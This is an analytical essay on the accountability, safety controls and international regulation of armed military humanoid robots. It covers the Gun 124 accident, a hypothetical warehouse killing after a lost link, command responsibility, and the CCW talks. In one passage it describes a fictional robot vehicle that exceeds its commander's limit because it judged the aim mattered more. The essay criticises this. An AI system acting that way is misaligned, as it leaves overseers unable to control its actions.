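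Humanoids could end up in the same trap, where commanders won't trust a robot without a shutdown drill and no unit has enough robots to develop one. A few unarmed robots carrying dummy rifles would be enough to start developing the drill. Fahey estimated that after something really bad happens, "it can take 10 or 20 years to try it again."

### Gun 124

The South African accident, on 12 October 2007, was far worse. A twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired on the soldiers around it during an exercise in the Northern Cape. Nine died and another 15 were injured, according to Mail & Guardian's *Nine soldiers killed in shooting accident* (2007).

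Because the gun was computerised, people soon asked whether software was to blame. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* shows how quickly the gun came to be called a "robot". The blog quotes an army spokesman who assumed the problem was mechanical. It also quotes a suspicion that the army had taken shortcuts in approving upgrades to the weapon. Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, thought a simple mechanical failure was more likely than a software fault. He suggested that a jammed shell might have set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

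A military board of inquiry led by a retired major general (Mail & Guardian, *Investigation into military accident under way*, 2007) also found a mechanical cause, though a different one. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports the board's finding that a part linking a selector lever to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The board and the police ruled out human negligence and software as causes. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota said that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

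Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He said the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops were missing. These would have kept the gun from turning outside a set arc and would have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. His claim is compatible with the board's account of the broken part, since the part could have broken without negligence and the missing end-stops could have let the failure kill people. Engelbrecht reports no reply from the board to this claim, and prosecutors were still expected to order an inquest. On this evidence, a mechanical failure is the best-supported cause, but whether there was negligence remains disputed.

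Accounts of the shooting differ too. The next day, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote in *9 killed in army horror* that the gun fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Lekota later told parliament that technicians had just finished repairing the gun, and that it swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. His figure is probably more reliable because officials had had time to examine the gun by then. But it is hard to reconcile with the report of the officer's attempt, because two seconds leaves almost no time for anyone to intervene.

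The link timeout in the calculation above is also two seconds. If Lekota was right, a weapon that waited that long before becoming safe would already have finished firing. An end-stop needs no timeout because it is a piece of metal that blocks the weapon's movement. A humanoid has no direct equivalent, since its arms have to move freely and its whole body can turn. The closest substitute is a lock on the rifle that physically blocks the trigger, whatever the arms are doing.

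### What armed personnel could do

No published rule appears to require armed guards when a humanoid shuts down. Soldiers would often be present anyway, but they might have four different duties, and being armed helps with only some of them.

One duty is to make the rifle safe. Somebody has to approach from outside the line of fire, remove the magazine and check the chamber before anyone else comes near. Army firing ranges already work on this principle, with an officer in charge and a safety officer controlling when people may move in front of the weapons. Directive 3000.09 also requires operators to follow "weapon system safety rules", which are official guidance on hazards such as unintended death. The steps for clearing a humanoid's rifle would fit in these rules.

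The person who clears the rifle needs weapons training but does not need to be armed. They also need to know that the robot is off, because a kneeling humanoid looks the same whether or not its arms have power. A plug that a soldier can pull out and hold up would be more convincing than a message on a screen. After a repair, everyone should stay clear of the robot until it has passed a test with an empty rifle, because Gun 124 failed just after technicians had worked on it.

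Armed personnel also have to guard the people who recover a broken robot. When Alex collapsed at Quantico, it was taken away on a gurney. In combat, at least two soldiers would have to carry an 80-kilogram machine, and neither could easily use a rifle while doing so. Others would need to watch the windows. This is ordinary infantry work against the enemy, not the robot, and it doesn't seem to need a special rule for humanoids. But recovery would put four or five soldiers at risk for one machine, so leaving it behind will often be better.

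If the soldiers leave the robot behind, they still have to keep it from the enemy, who could take the rifle at once and the radio codes, maps and software soon after. Under the 2012 directive, designers had to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version dropped that phrase, a change Human Rights Watch criticised. A Pentagon official said the department had removed the word "control" for technical accuracy and because it raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The change makes little practical difference, because the new text still calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the danger of unauthorised people interfering with the weapon.

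Neither version requires soldiers to guard a disabled robot or destroy it. A unit could shoot or blow up the important parts if it can do so without endangering residents. A remote command to erase the software can't reach a robot that has lost its connection, so the robot would need a timer that triggers the erasure. The erasure should leave intact a protected record of the robot's last actions, which may be the only evidence of who was responsible if the robot has just shot somebody.

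Armed guards would be least useful for the remaining duty, using force against a robot that won't stop, although this is probably what many people imagine they would do. A guard would have to notice the malfunction, decide that the movement wasn't legitimate, aim and hit something vital before the robot fired a burst. Alex has ballistic protection, so a rifle bullet might not disable it. In a small room, the bullet might also hit a soldier or a resident on the other side. A shot through the knee would bring the robot down with its weapon still loaded and perhaps still working.

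The closest thing to a rule required people to be near the machine, not to be armed. The 2012 directive exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they protected a manned installation or platform. Scharre explains that this put people beside the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text extended the exemption to networked weapons with nobody beside them. Neither exemption would cover a humanoid that selected people as targets, but the older idea of keeping someone close enough to shut the weapon down by hand suits such a robot well. Whoever is responsible for stopping the robot should have a control that works without the radio or the main computer, and should not have to cross the robot's line of fire to reach it.

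During live-fire trials, a guard behind cover with a heavy enough weapon might still be worth having as a last resort. But an official deciding whether to accept the risk of such a trial shouldn't assume the guard reduces it much, because relying on a person's reaction is among the weakest remedies under Military Standard 882E. A lock that blocks the robot's trigger would protect everyone better, including the guard.

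## The chain of command and who answers for a robot's acts

If the trigger lock on a humanoid robot fails and the robot kills someone it should have spared, investigators will want to know whom to hold responsible. Several people will have made decisions about the robot, some of them years earlier, and not all of these people take orders from the officer at the scene.

### The people around one robot

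An army would presumably list a humanoid as equipment, with a serial number. The robot would have no rank and could not hold authority over anyone. S. Kate Devitt, in *Meaningful Human Command*, follows legal scholars who hold that every military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. At least four people would normally work around the robot, and the table shows how American practice would probably treat them.

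| Person | Role | Under military orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Orders the mission and limits the use of force | Yes |
| Operator | Steers the robot or gives it tasks, and may select targets | Yes, if a soldier |
| Maintainer | Charges, repairs and updates it | Yes, if a soldier, though contractors often maintain new equipment |
| Company engineer | Diagnoses faults and writes software patches | No, works under a contract |

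A captain can order a sergeant to keep a robot out of a house, but she can't order a contractor's engineer to rewrite the robot's software. The engineer answers to an employer, and only a government contracting officer can change what the contract requires. American courts-martial can try civilians who accompany the forces in a declared war or a contingency operation, though prosecutors have rarely used this power. The power lets the military punish an engineer afterwards but doesn't put the engineer in the captain's chain of command.

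New robots need the manufacturer's staff nearby. Mike LeBlanc, from the company that makes the Phantom, took the robot to Ukraine himself. International law protects such staff as civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. An engineer who put on the headset to free a stuck robot while it was aiming at somebody would very probably be taking a direct part, and the enemy could lawfully shoot at the engineer. A unit would do well to decide beforehand that only soldiers may operate the controls of an armed humanoid.

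Soldiers may also start to treat the robot as one of themselves. *Meaningful Human Command*, a paper by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues, describes a hypothetical supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily conclude that it had bonded with him, when a quirk in its training had made it favour a familiar beacon. People would probably make this mistake more readily about a humanoid robot. The mistake matters after a shooting, because people may settle for "the robot decided to fire" instead of establishing who was responsible.

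### Supplying robots and commanding them

In the American system, the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip units, while combatant commanders direct those units in operations. A humanoid's operator might therefore train under one commander and operate the robot in combat under another.

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*, reports that the command is to have "service-like authorities" to spread robotic equipment across the forces. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team that has a year to prepare the command. Each military department is also phasing in new career paths for people who work with autonomous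 systems.

According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November gives the Department of Defense until 31 December to discuss the command's powers with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander. The command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The department could presumably start much of the buying and training that way, without a full command.

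Published descriptions of the Autonomous Warfare Command suggest a supplier more than a battlefield headquarters. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, describes a command that would build robotic capabilities and provide them to the rest of the military, which already has 11 combatant commands. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth put the manager of the department's unmanned-systems portfolio in charge of Project Agincourt. But the approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power", and nobody has publicly explained whether that means directing attacks or supplying units that others direct.

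The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar in June, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The committee's text is clearer about the command's role in combat. The Arms Control Association quotes a provision that gives the command "operational employment through other combatant commands". In *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare*, Wicker, the committee's chairman, writes that the command isn't meant to be a standalone fighting force and would mainly support the regional commands.

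| | Autonomous Warfare Command | Senate committee's command |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Four-star officer | Four-star officer |
| Supplying and training | "Service-like" powers, to be discussed with Congress | Training, doctrine and limited buying powers |
| Testing | No special powers announced | Special test and evaluation powers |
| Battle | Role not spelled out | Works through other commands |
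| Later | Initial capability by October 2027 | Services eventually take over preparing the forces |

The Senate column's entries on buying and testing powers are based on committee staff quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). If one headquarters both buys and tests a humanoid, and is judged by how quickly it delivers, it has a reason to accept its own tests as sufficient.

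The heading of Section 917 in the U.S. Senate bill, "Establishment of United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command", leaves unclear whether the bill would require the command or only permit it. The Senate Armed Services Committee summary uses the word "permitting", while the Arms Control Association says the committee wants to mandate the command.

Both plans face doubts from people who think robots belong with the units that use them. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute told its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment and don't suit centralised control. *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2026) relays a letter's argument that the Senate's version would "greatly complicate" the development, purchase and use of every service's unmanned systems. An 80-kilogram humanoid isn't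 really personal equipment, but Carr's objection to centralised control still applies to the order to enter a house, which has to come from somebody who knows what is happening outside.

Under the Senate's plan, a captain in a regional command would order the humanoid into battle, and the general who supplied it would be outside the captain's chain of command. If the robot killed the wrong person, that general might have to explain its training and software but would not be the operator's superior in the fight. Hegseth's command would probably work the same way, though the powers it is finally given could change that.

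### A surrender in a warehouse

Suppose an American captain sends an armed humanoid into a warehouse where enemy soldiers are hiding. Its operator, a sergeant, has to select every target, so the robot is a semi-autonomous weapon and needed no senior review. The sergeant sees a man with a rifle behind some crates and selects him. The rest takes five seconds:

- At 0 seconds, the robot accepts the target but has no clear line of fire.
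- At 2 seconds, a concrete wall cuts the link.
- At 4 seconds, the man drops his rifle and raises both hands.
- At 5 seconds, the robot gets a clear line of fire and kills him.

A lock that blocked the trigger within a quarter of a second of losing the signal would have saved him. The most important decision in the case was therefore to leave the rifle able to fire after the signal was lost, and the person who made it was probably nowhere near the warehouse.

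The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered, and they bind the United States. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined, protects anyone an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. That wording assumes the attacker is looking, but no person was looking at the fourth second.

If a robot kills someone who is surrendering, a criminal court can't convict anyone without proof of a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. The United States isn't a party to the statute, but its own War Crimes Act covers breaches of the Hague rule against killing people who have surrendered, and its military code includes lesser charges that require only carelessness.

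| Who | Charge or claim | Mental element | Prospects in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Killing a surrendered soldier | Knew of the surrender and meant to kill | Fails |
| Operator | Negligent homicide or dereliction of duty | Carelessness | Weak, unless the operator ignored a procedure |
| Captain | Ordering a war crime | Intended it or, in some courts, knew it was substantially likely | Fails without earlier warnings |
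| Captain | Command responsibility | Knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime | Fails, because no subordinate committed one |
| Approving official | Dereliction of duty, if a serving officer | Carelessness | Possible if tests had shown the danger |
| Manufacturer | Civil claim for a defective product | None under strict liability | Courts would probably dismiss it |
| State | Breach of the law of war | Usually none | The strongest claim |

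The sergeant lawfully selected an armed enemy and didn't know that the man later surrendered. If the man had instead raised his hands in the first second, while the link still worked, and the sergeant had seen this and left him selected, the sergeant would have let the robot kill someone who had plainly surrendered. Murder would then be a realistic charge. The lesser charges depend on the unit's procedures. If those required operators to cancel every selection when the signal weakened, skipping that step could be negligent.

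The captain's order to search a defended building was an ordinary one. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could convict an officer of ordering a crime only if the officer was at least aware of a substantial likelihood that the crime would follow. A captain who knew nothing about the robot's weakness lacked that awareness. But if the robot had shot at surrendering role-players in training the week before, a captain who had heard about this and sent it behind concrete anyway might face a manslaughter charge under American military law, which punishes deaths caused by culpable negligence.

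If engineers had rated the danger of firing after a lost link as high, the official who accepted that risk might be the Army's acquisition chief. The chief is a civilian, ordinarily outside military law, and would say that the directive allows such a design. Prosecutors would also struggle to connect an approval signed in Washington with one shot fired two years later. They would have a better case if the chief had seen the robot fail surrender tests and hidden the results. More often, the chief would face a hearing in Congress or lose the job.

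The International Criminal Court can try only people, so it couldn't try the robot's manufacturer. It could try an engineer, but under the Rome Statute a person who assists a crime must act for the purpose of making it easier, and few engineers whose robot killed prisoners would have had that purpose.

A civil claim is easier in principle, because many American states hold makers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but two lines of cases protect military suppliers. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that a contractor isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. The maker of a humanoid designed for car factories might struggle to show that the government approved such specifications, but it could turn to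 the defence in the second line of cases.

That defence goes back to a lawsuit over the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Some victims' relatives sued the government and the companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because Congress had barred suits against the government over combat and the court extended that protection to the suppliers. Four years later the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

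The payment shows why the state is the most promising target for a claim. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state at war is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, even if nobody proves that an individual meant to break the law. The government could still argue that it broke no rule because nobody could have recognised the surrender while the link was down, but the better argument is that its forces chose to send a weapon that couldn't recognise one. Even then, the dead man's family would usually depend on their own government to bring the claim, and governments often trade such claims away at the end of a war.

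### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

Command responsibility seems like the obvious doctrine to apply to a robot's acts, because it covers officers for crimes they didn't personally commit. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945 for failing to restrain his troops. Under the modern doctrine, a prosecutor has to prove that the officer had effective control over a subordinate, knew or should have known of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

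A robot can't commit a crime. Killing a surrendered soldier is a war crime only if the killer had the required state of mind, and the software in the warehouse had none that a court would recognise. The captain's human subordinate, the sergeant, committed no crime either, so the captain can't be convicted of failing to prevent one.

Other parts of the doctrine fit just as badly. A commander learns that a soldier is dangerous from complaints, rumours and a disciplinary record, but the warning signs about a robot may be in a test report the company never received. The duty to punish makes no sense for a machine, although the captain can still report the killing and preserve the robot's records of its targets.

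Legislators could adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating a robot's act as if a soldier had committed it, then asking whether the commander knew or should have known of the danger. Officers would then have a strong reason to ask for test results before accepting a robot. But a captain could also become criminally liable because an engineer on another continent had changed the software overnight. A fairer version would cover only dangers that someone had explained to the captain in terms an infantry officer could use.

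Existing law handles a second shooting better than the first. Anyone who reads the report of the warehouse killing knows that the robot may fire on someone who has surrendered if its link fails. An officer who then uses it the same way the next day is knowingly taking that risk, and prosecutors can charge the officer with manslaughter or dereliction without having to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. But a captain can ground only one company's robots, so someone more senior has to ground every robot with the same software. A command that supplied them all would be well placed to do this, provided that it had a clear legal duty to act.

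### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought these difficulties were moral as well as legal. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, and he could find nobody who could fairly be held responsible for these.

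Blaming the programmers may be unfair if they warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people. A machine that learns from experience will also do things its programmers couldn't predict, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander gave an order, but the more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less the order explains its choice. Blaming the machine is useless because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

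Sparrow's argument is about highly autonomous machines. In the warehouse, a person chose the target, so the case is quite different from the one he describes. But the robot killed a man in circumstances nobody had considered, and no individual clearly deserves punishment for it. A weaker version of the gap in responsibility can evidently appear with a fairly simple robot.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that the gap is an illusion, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment. They are right that people made those decisions, and investigators can look for fault in them. But each person in the chain may have acted reasonably, and a series of reasonable decisions doesn't make anyone guilty.

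A better reply is that ordinary war has the same gap. Soldiers sometimes shoot a man just as he drops his rifle, and an artillery shell can land on people who surrendered after the crew fired it. Courts don't usually convict anyone for such honest mistakes, and few people conclude that rifles and artillery are therefore immoral. One reason to treat robots differently is that a soldier who shot too soon can be questioned about what he saw. Another is that thousands of humanoids with the same software could all make the same mistake before anyone fixed it.

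The law could also assign liability in advance, as many countries do with the owners of dangerous animals. The state would pay for every unlawful killing by its robots, whoever was at fault. This would compensate the victims' families and give the government a reason to buy better robots. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted somebody to deserve the blame, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost.

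Putting a person in the loop doesn't reliably close the responsibility gap. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to an operator, from causal responsibility, how much the operator actually affects the outcome. An operator can have a lot of role responsibility and very little causal responsibility. Such a person may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that the rest of the system caused.

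Their model measures the operator's causal share with information theory. Roughly, if *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is everything the automation did, the share is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the automation did, and the bottom line is the total uncertainty. Suppose software labels half the people it sees as targets, and the operator follows its label 95% of the time, whichever label it gives. The outcome starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and about 0.29 bits remain after the label is known, so the operator's share is about 29%. If the operator follows the label 99% of the time, the share falls to about 8%, even though a person still makes every decision.

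The figure measures an operator's influence but not the quality of their judgement, so an operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%. The model also leaves out time, which was decisive in the warehouse, where the operator had full influence at 0 seconds and none after 2 seconds. The figure is still a useful warning that a person's click doesn't prove the person was in charge. If the sergeant had approved the software's last 200 suggestions without rejecting one, the people who designed that arrangement deserve at least as much scrutiny as the sergeant.

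### Meaningful human command

Both papers called *Meaningful Human Command* propose ways to make commanders responsible for a robot's acts without requiring them to watch its every movement. Meaningful human control, the better-known standard, usually requires a person who can understand the weapon and intervene in time. Under meaningful human command, people instead exercise most of their judgement when they give the orders. The two papers approach this differently, which matters most when something unexpected happens.

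Hepworth and colleagues build on mission command, in which commanders leave the details to subordinates. They accept that some of it transfers badly to machines, since a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander in return. In their approach, accountability would rest on the controls and norms of the whole team. Armies do work this way, but criminal courts punish individuals, and when a unit is accountable as a whole, there may be no individual member to hold accountable.

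In their fictional example, an unarmed robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches surgery.

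The vehicle probably did the right thing, since the extra two percentage points would amount to 48 seconds on a 40-minute journey. But the principle is dangerous for an armed humanoid. The vehicle exceeded a limit when nobody could correct it, because it judged that the commander's aim mattered more. By the same reasoning, a robot ordered to clear the warehouse might decide that the aim justifies firing without permission. Limits on the use of force would have to be absolute, even if the robot can be flexible about its route.

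Devitt's advance control directive is stricter. Before the machine goes out of contact, the commander decides what it may do, with help from lawyers, engineers and other specialists, and after practising in simulations that slow down fast events. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the document, and the right-hand column shows how a captain might fill it in for the warehouse.

| Devitt's heading, shortened | Invented entry for the humanoid |
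|---|---|
| Description of the machine | Weighs 80 kilograms, sees poorly in smoke |
| Operating conditions | Indoors, dry floor, no residents |
| Permitted missions | Search the ground floor for up to 20 minutes |
| Legal obligations | Attack nobody who is surrendering or badly wounded |
| Commander's goals and attitude to risk | Lose the robot rather than fire in doubt |
| Lines of responsibility | Maker: trigger lock. Captain: permission to fire. Sergeant: choice of target |
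| Safety procedures | Lock the rifle as soon as the link fails |
| Damage and recovery | Leave the robot if it falls under fire |
| Records | Keep video, target selections and the time of any lost link |

The lines of responsibility are the most useful part of the directive for an investigator, because they separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. If the robot fired although the directive said to lock the rifle, the investigator turns to the manufacturer and the testers. If the captain had crossed out that instruction so that the robot could keep up covering fire, the captain's signature shows that the captain knew of the danger and accepted it. If the sergeant selected a target outside the permitted area, the directive would show that too.

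But a signature can't replace the mental element. The captain would still need to have intended the killing, or to have been reckless or careless about it, depending on the charge. The document would mainly be evidence of what the captain knew. Devitt, who says she isn't a lawyer, leaves the legal form to others. She argues that a commander who signs under pressure or on partial information isn't morally responsible for the result. If an army handed a captain a finished directive to sign an hour before an attack, the signature would therefore not make the captain morally responsible, and the captain could become another crumple zone.

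The strongest evidence against the idea comes from the medical documents that inspired it. Devitt concedes a "wealth of evidence" that advance care directives fail to influence the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients can't anticipate every combination of symptoms and treatments. She answers that machines are easier to limit than illnesses, so a commander may be able to plan adequately for a small set of functions. That is plausible for a robot that searches an empty building, but much less so for one that has to deal with people, who may surrender by raising their hands, waving a shirt, lying down, or calling out in a language the robot doesn't process.

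The medical comparison also fails on consent. Patients who sign a directive accept risks to themselves, and a relative or doctor can still interpret their wishes at the bedside. A commander signs for risks that will fall mostly on other people, and nobody stands beside the robot to notice when the situation no longer matches the document. Devitt answers the objection that commanders don't risk their own bodies by saying that they risk moral injury, the lasting harm of having caused something they believe was wrong. That risk is real, but the people the robot might harm, such as the man with his hands up, still haven't consented to the risk they face.

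When events don't go to plan, Devitt's machine must stay within what its commander authorised, while the vehicle in Hepworth's example uses its own judgement about the commander's aim. A humanoid with a rifle should probably follow Devitt's approach, with "don't fire" as the instruction for every situation the directive doesn't cover. The robot would then miss some chances to protect soldiers, and an enemy could exploit its caution by creating confusion. But a commander can reasonably answer for that choice, because the commander made it beforehand and it applies to everyone in the building.

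The new command, if created, could write the technical entries for such a directive, since its staff would know the robot's software and test results. The captain would have to write the entries about the building, the people inside and the permission to fire, and would need the right to refuse the robot if the technical entries didn't make sense.

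## International talks on autonomous weapons

A directive like Devitt's would bind only the army that adopted it. Governments have been discussing common rules for autonomous weapons since 2013, and in November 2026 they agreed to keep discussing them until 2028. The talks cover autonomous weapons in general, so applying their texts to humanoids requires some inference.

### A forum that needs everyone's consent

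The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and many governments want to add one on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties took up the subject in 2013 with informal meetings. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which delegations represent their states, later took over.

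The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Most countries at the 2021 review conference wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons don't bind states. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging the CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). This left the work with the CCW, where a single state can block it.

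The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The group's task was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so those elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or neither. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them voting parties to the convention.

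Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the review conference in November to start those negotiations. It refused after talks that ran into the morning of 21 November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The 2021 conference had already agreed to "elaborate" possible measures, but the parties now also have a date and an agreed set of elements to start from.

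### A humanoid in a block of flats

Suppose enemy soldiers are firing from a block of flats where some residents remain, and a captain sends in an armed humanoid that can choose its own targets. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), shows what the expert group thought the captain should have to do. The group changed the text before adopting its report the following September, and delegates' statements reveal some of what it dropped.

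The draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It therefore does not cover an unarmed humanoid. A humanoid holding an ordinary rifle is less clear because the robot and the rifle can be separated, but the word "functionally" suggests that the draft covers them if they work together.

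On the last day of the September session, the group's chair said the definition depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the group had declined to base it on a weapon's purpose or primary function. This is stricter than the American directive, which can exempt a weapon from senior review because of its intended use. A humanoid whose software could select targets by itself would apparently count as an autonomous weapon even if its army promised to leave that choice to an operator.

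The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. If nobody has tested how the robot treats frightened residents in dark rooms, the captain would struggle to anticipate and limit its effects. In its comments on the July version, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), reads this provision as applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

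The draft is less strict about "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which a state "should" ensure through several measures. One is to limit the scale of the operation, which the captain might do as follows.

| What the draft would limit | Setting for the flats | How it could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Soldiers carrying weapons | A resident picks up a dropped rifle to throw it out of the window |
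| Duration | 15 minutes | A family comes out of hiding after five |
| Area | Third floor | A bullet goes through a thin wall into the next stairwell |
| Number of engagements | Two, then wait for a person | A third soldier attacks the squad behind the robot |

The limit on engagements may be the most useful for a humanoid. If each engagement involves one person, a robot with faulty software could shoot at most two people before somebody looked at what had happened. The area limit is weaker than it seems, because a robot that stays inside the area can still fire beyond it.

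The draft also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The captain can't complete this assessment from outside the building. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, notes that the Department of Defense's law of war manual requires confirmation that the object of an attack is the intended target. An operator who selects a particular target can confirm this before sending the weapon. But Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that nobody can fully verify an autonomous weapon's targets when activating it. The captain may know that soldiers hold the third floor, but not who is behind the kitchen door. Either a person must check through the robot's camera or the software must do it.

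Another measure would prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning on the spot. A robot that heard shots from the fourth floor couldn't extend its search there without asking. This limit seems to have been dropped at the very end of the talks. France listed it among the missing elements a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Türkiye had earlier said that a clause, apparently the same one, did not rule out autonomous self-protection within limits a person had authorised. A humanoid protecting itself on a staircase might treat a resident who grabs its arm to get past as an attacker.

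Finally, under the draft, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it should have a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A robot beyond radio range could comply by locking its own rifle. Self-destruction would be dangerous in a stairwell. The draft doesn't define "timely" or require a way to cancel one target without shutting down the robot. A switch for the whole machine would be enough, though an operator might hesitate to use it if the robot could fall on someone.

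France also wanted rules on the legal review of modified systems, which were missing. Such rules matter a lot for humanoids, whose behaviour may change with each software update. The chair had already removed a paragraph against states making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

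### Control and judgment

Campaigners usually ask for meaningful human control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally want more than a person pressing a button. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* quotes a demanding version by the scholar Peter Asaro, in which the person who verifies a target and starts an attack must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. An operator with two seconds to approve each shot would be in the loop but would fail Asaro's test. Devitt notes that people disagree about what makes control "meaningful", and that some ask why "control" alone isn't enough.

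The United States also objects to the word "control". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, American officials consider it misleading and too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. They prefer "judgment", which a person can exercise in advance. The American delegation argued that automation can implement judgment. For example, a captain who programs the rifle to lock outside the third floor has put one of her decisions into the software.

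A judgment made in advance is less useful once circumstances change. The captain may have correctly judged that no residents were on the third floor, but if a family then runs up the stairs, someone has to be able to stop the robot.

In 2025 the American delegation said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. The delegation opposed combining judgment and control into a single standard because states interpret them differently. By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment", and the United States praised the paragraphs that explained it.

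The new word order leaves "human" attached only to "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Firlej and Taeihagh use "indirect control" to mean the trust people can place in a system's performance. If states read the text that way, an army could claim to control a humanoid because it had tested the robot well, even if nobody could reach the robot once it was inside a building.

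### A ban on targeting people

In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC wants states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

Under this proposal, the captain couldn't let the humanoid choose whom to shoot in the flats, but she could send it in if an operator selected each person. An autonomous weapon also couldn't target the building, because a block of flats isn't a military objective by nature, though soldiers may make it one by firing from it.

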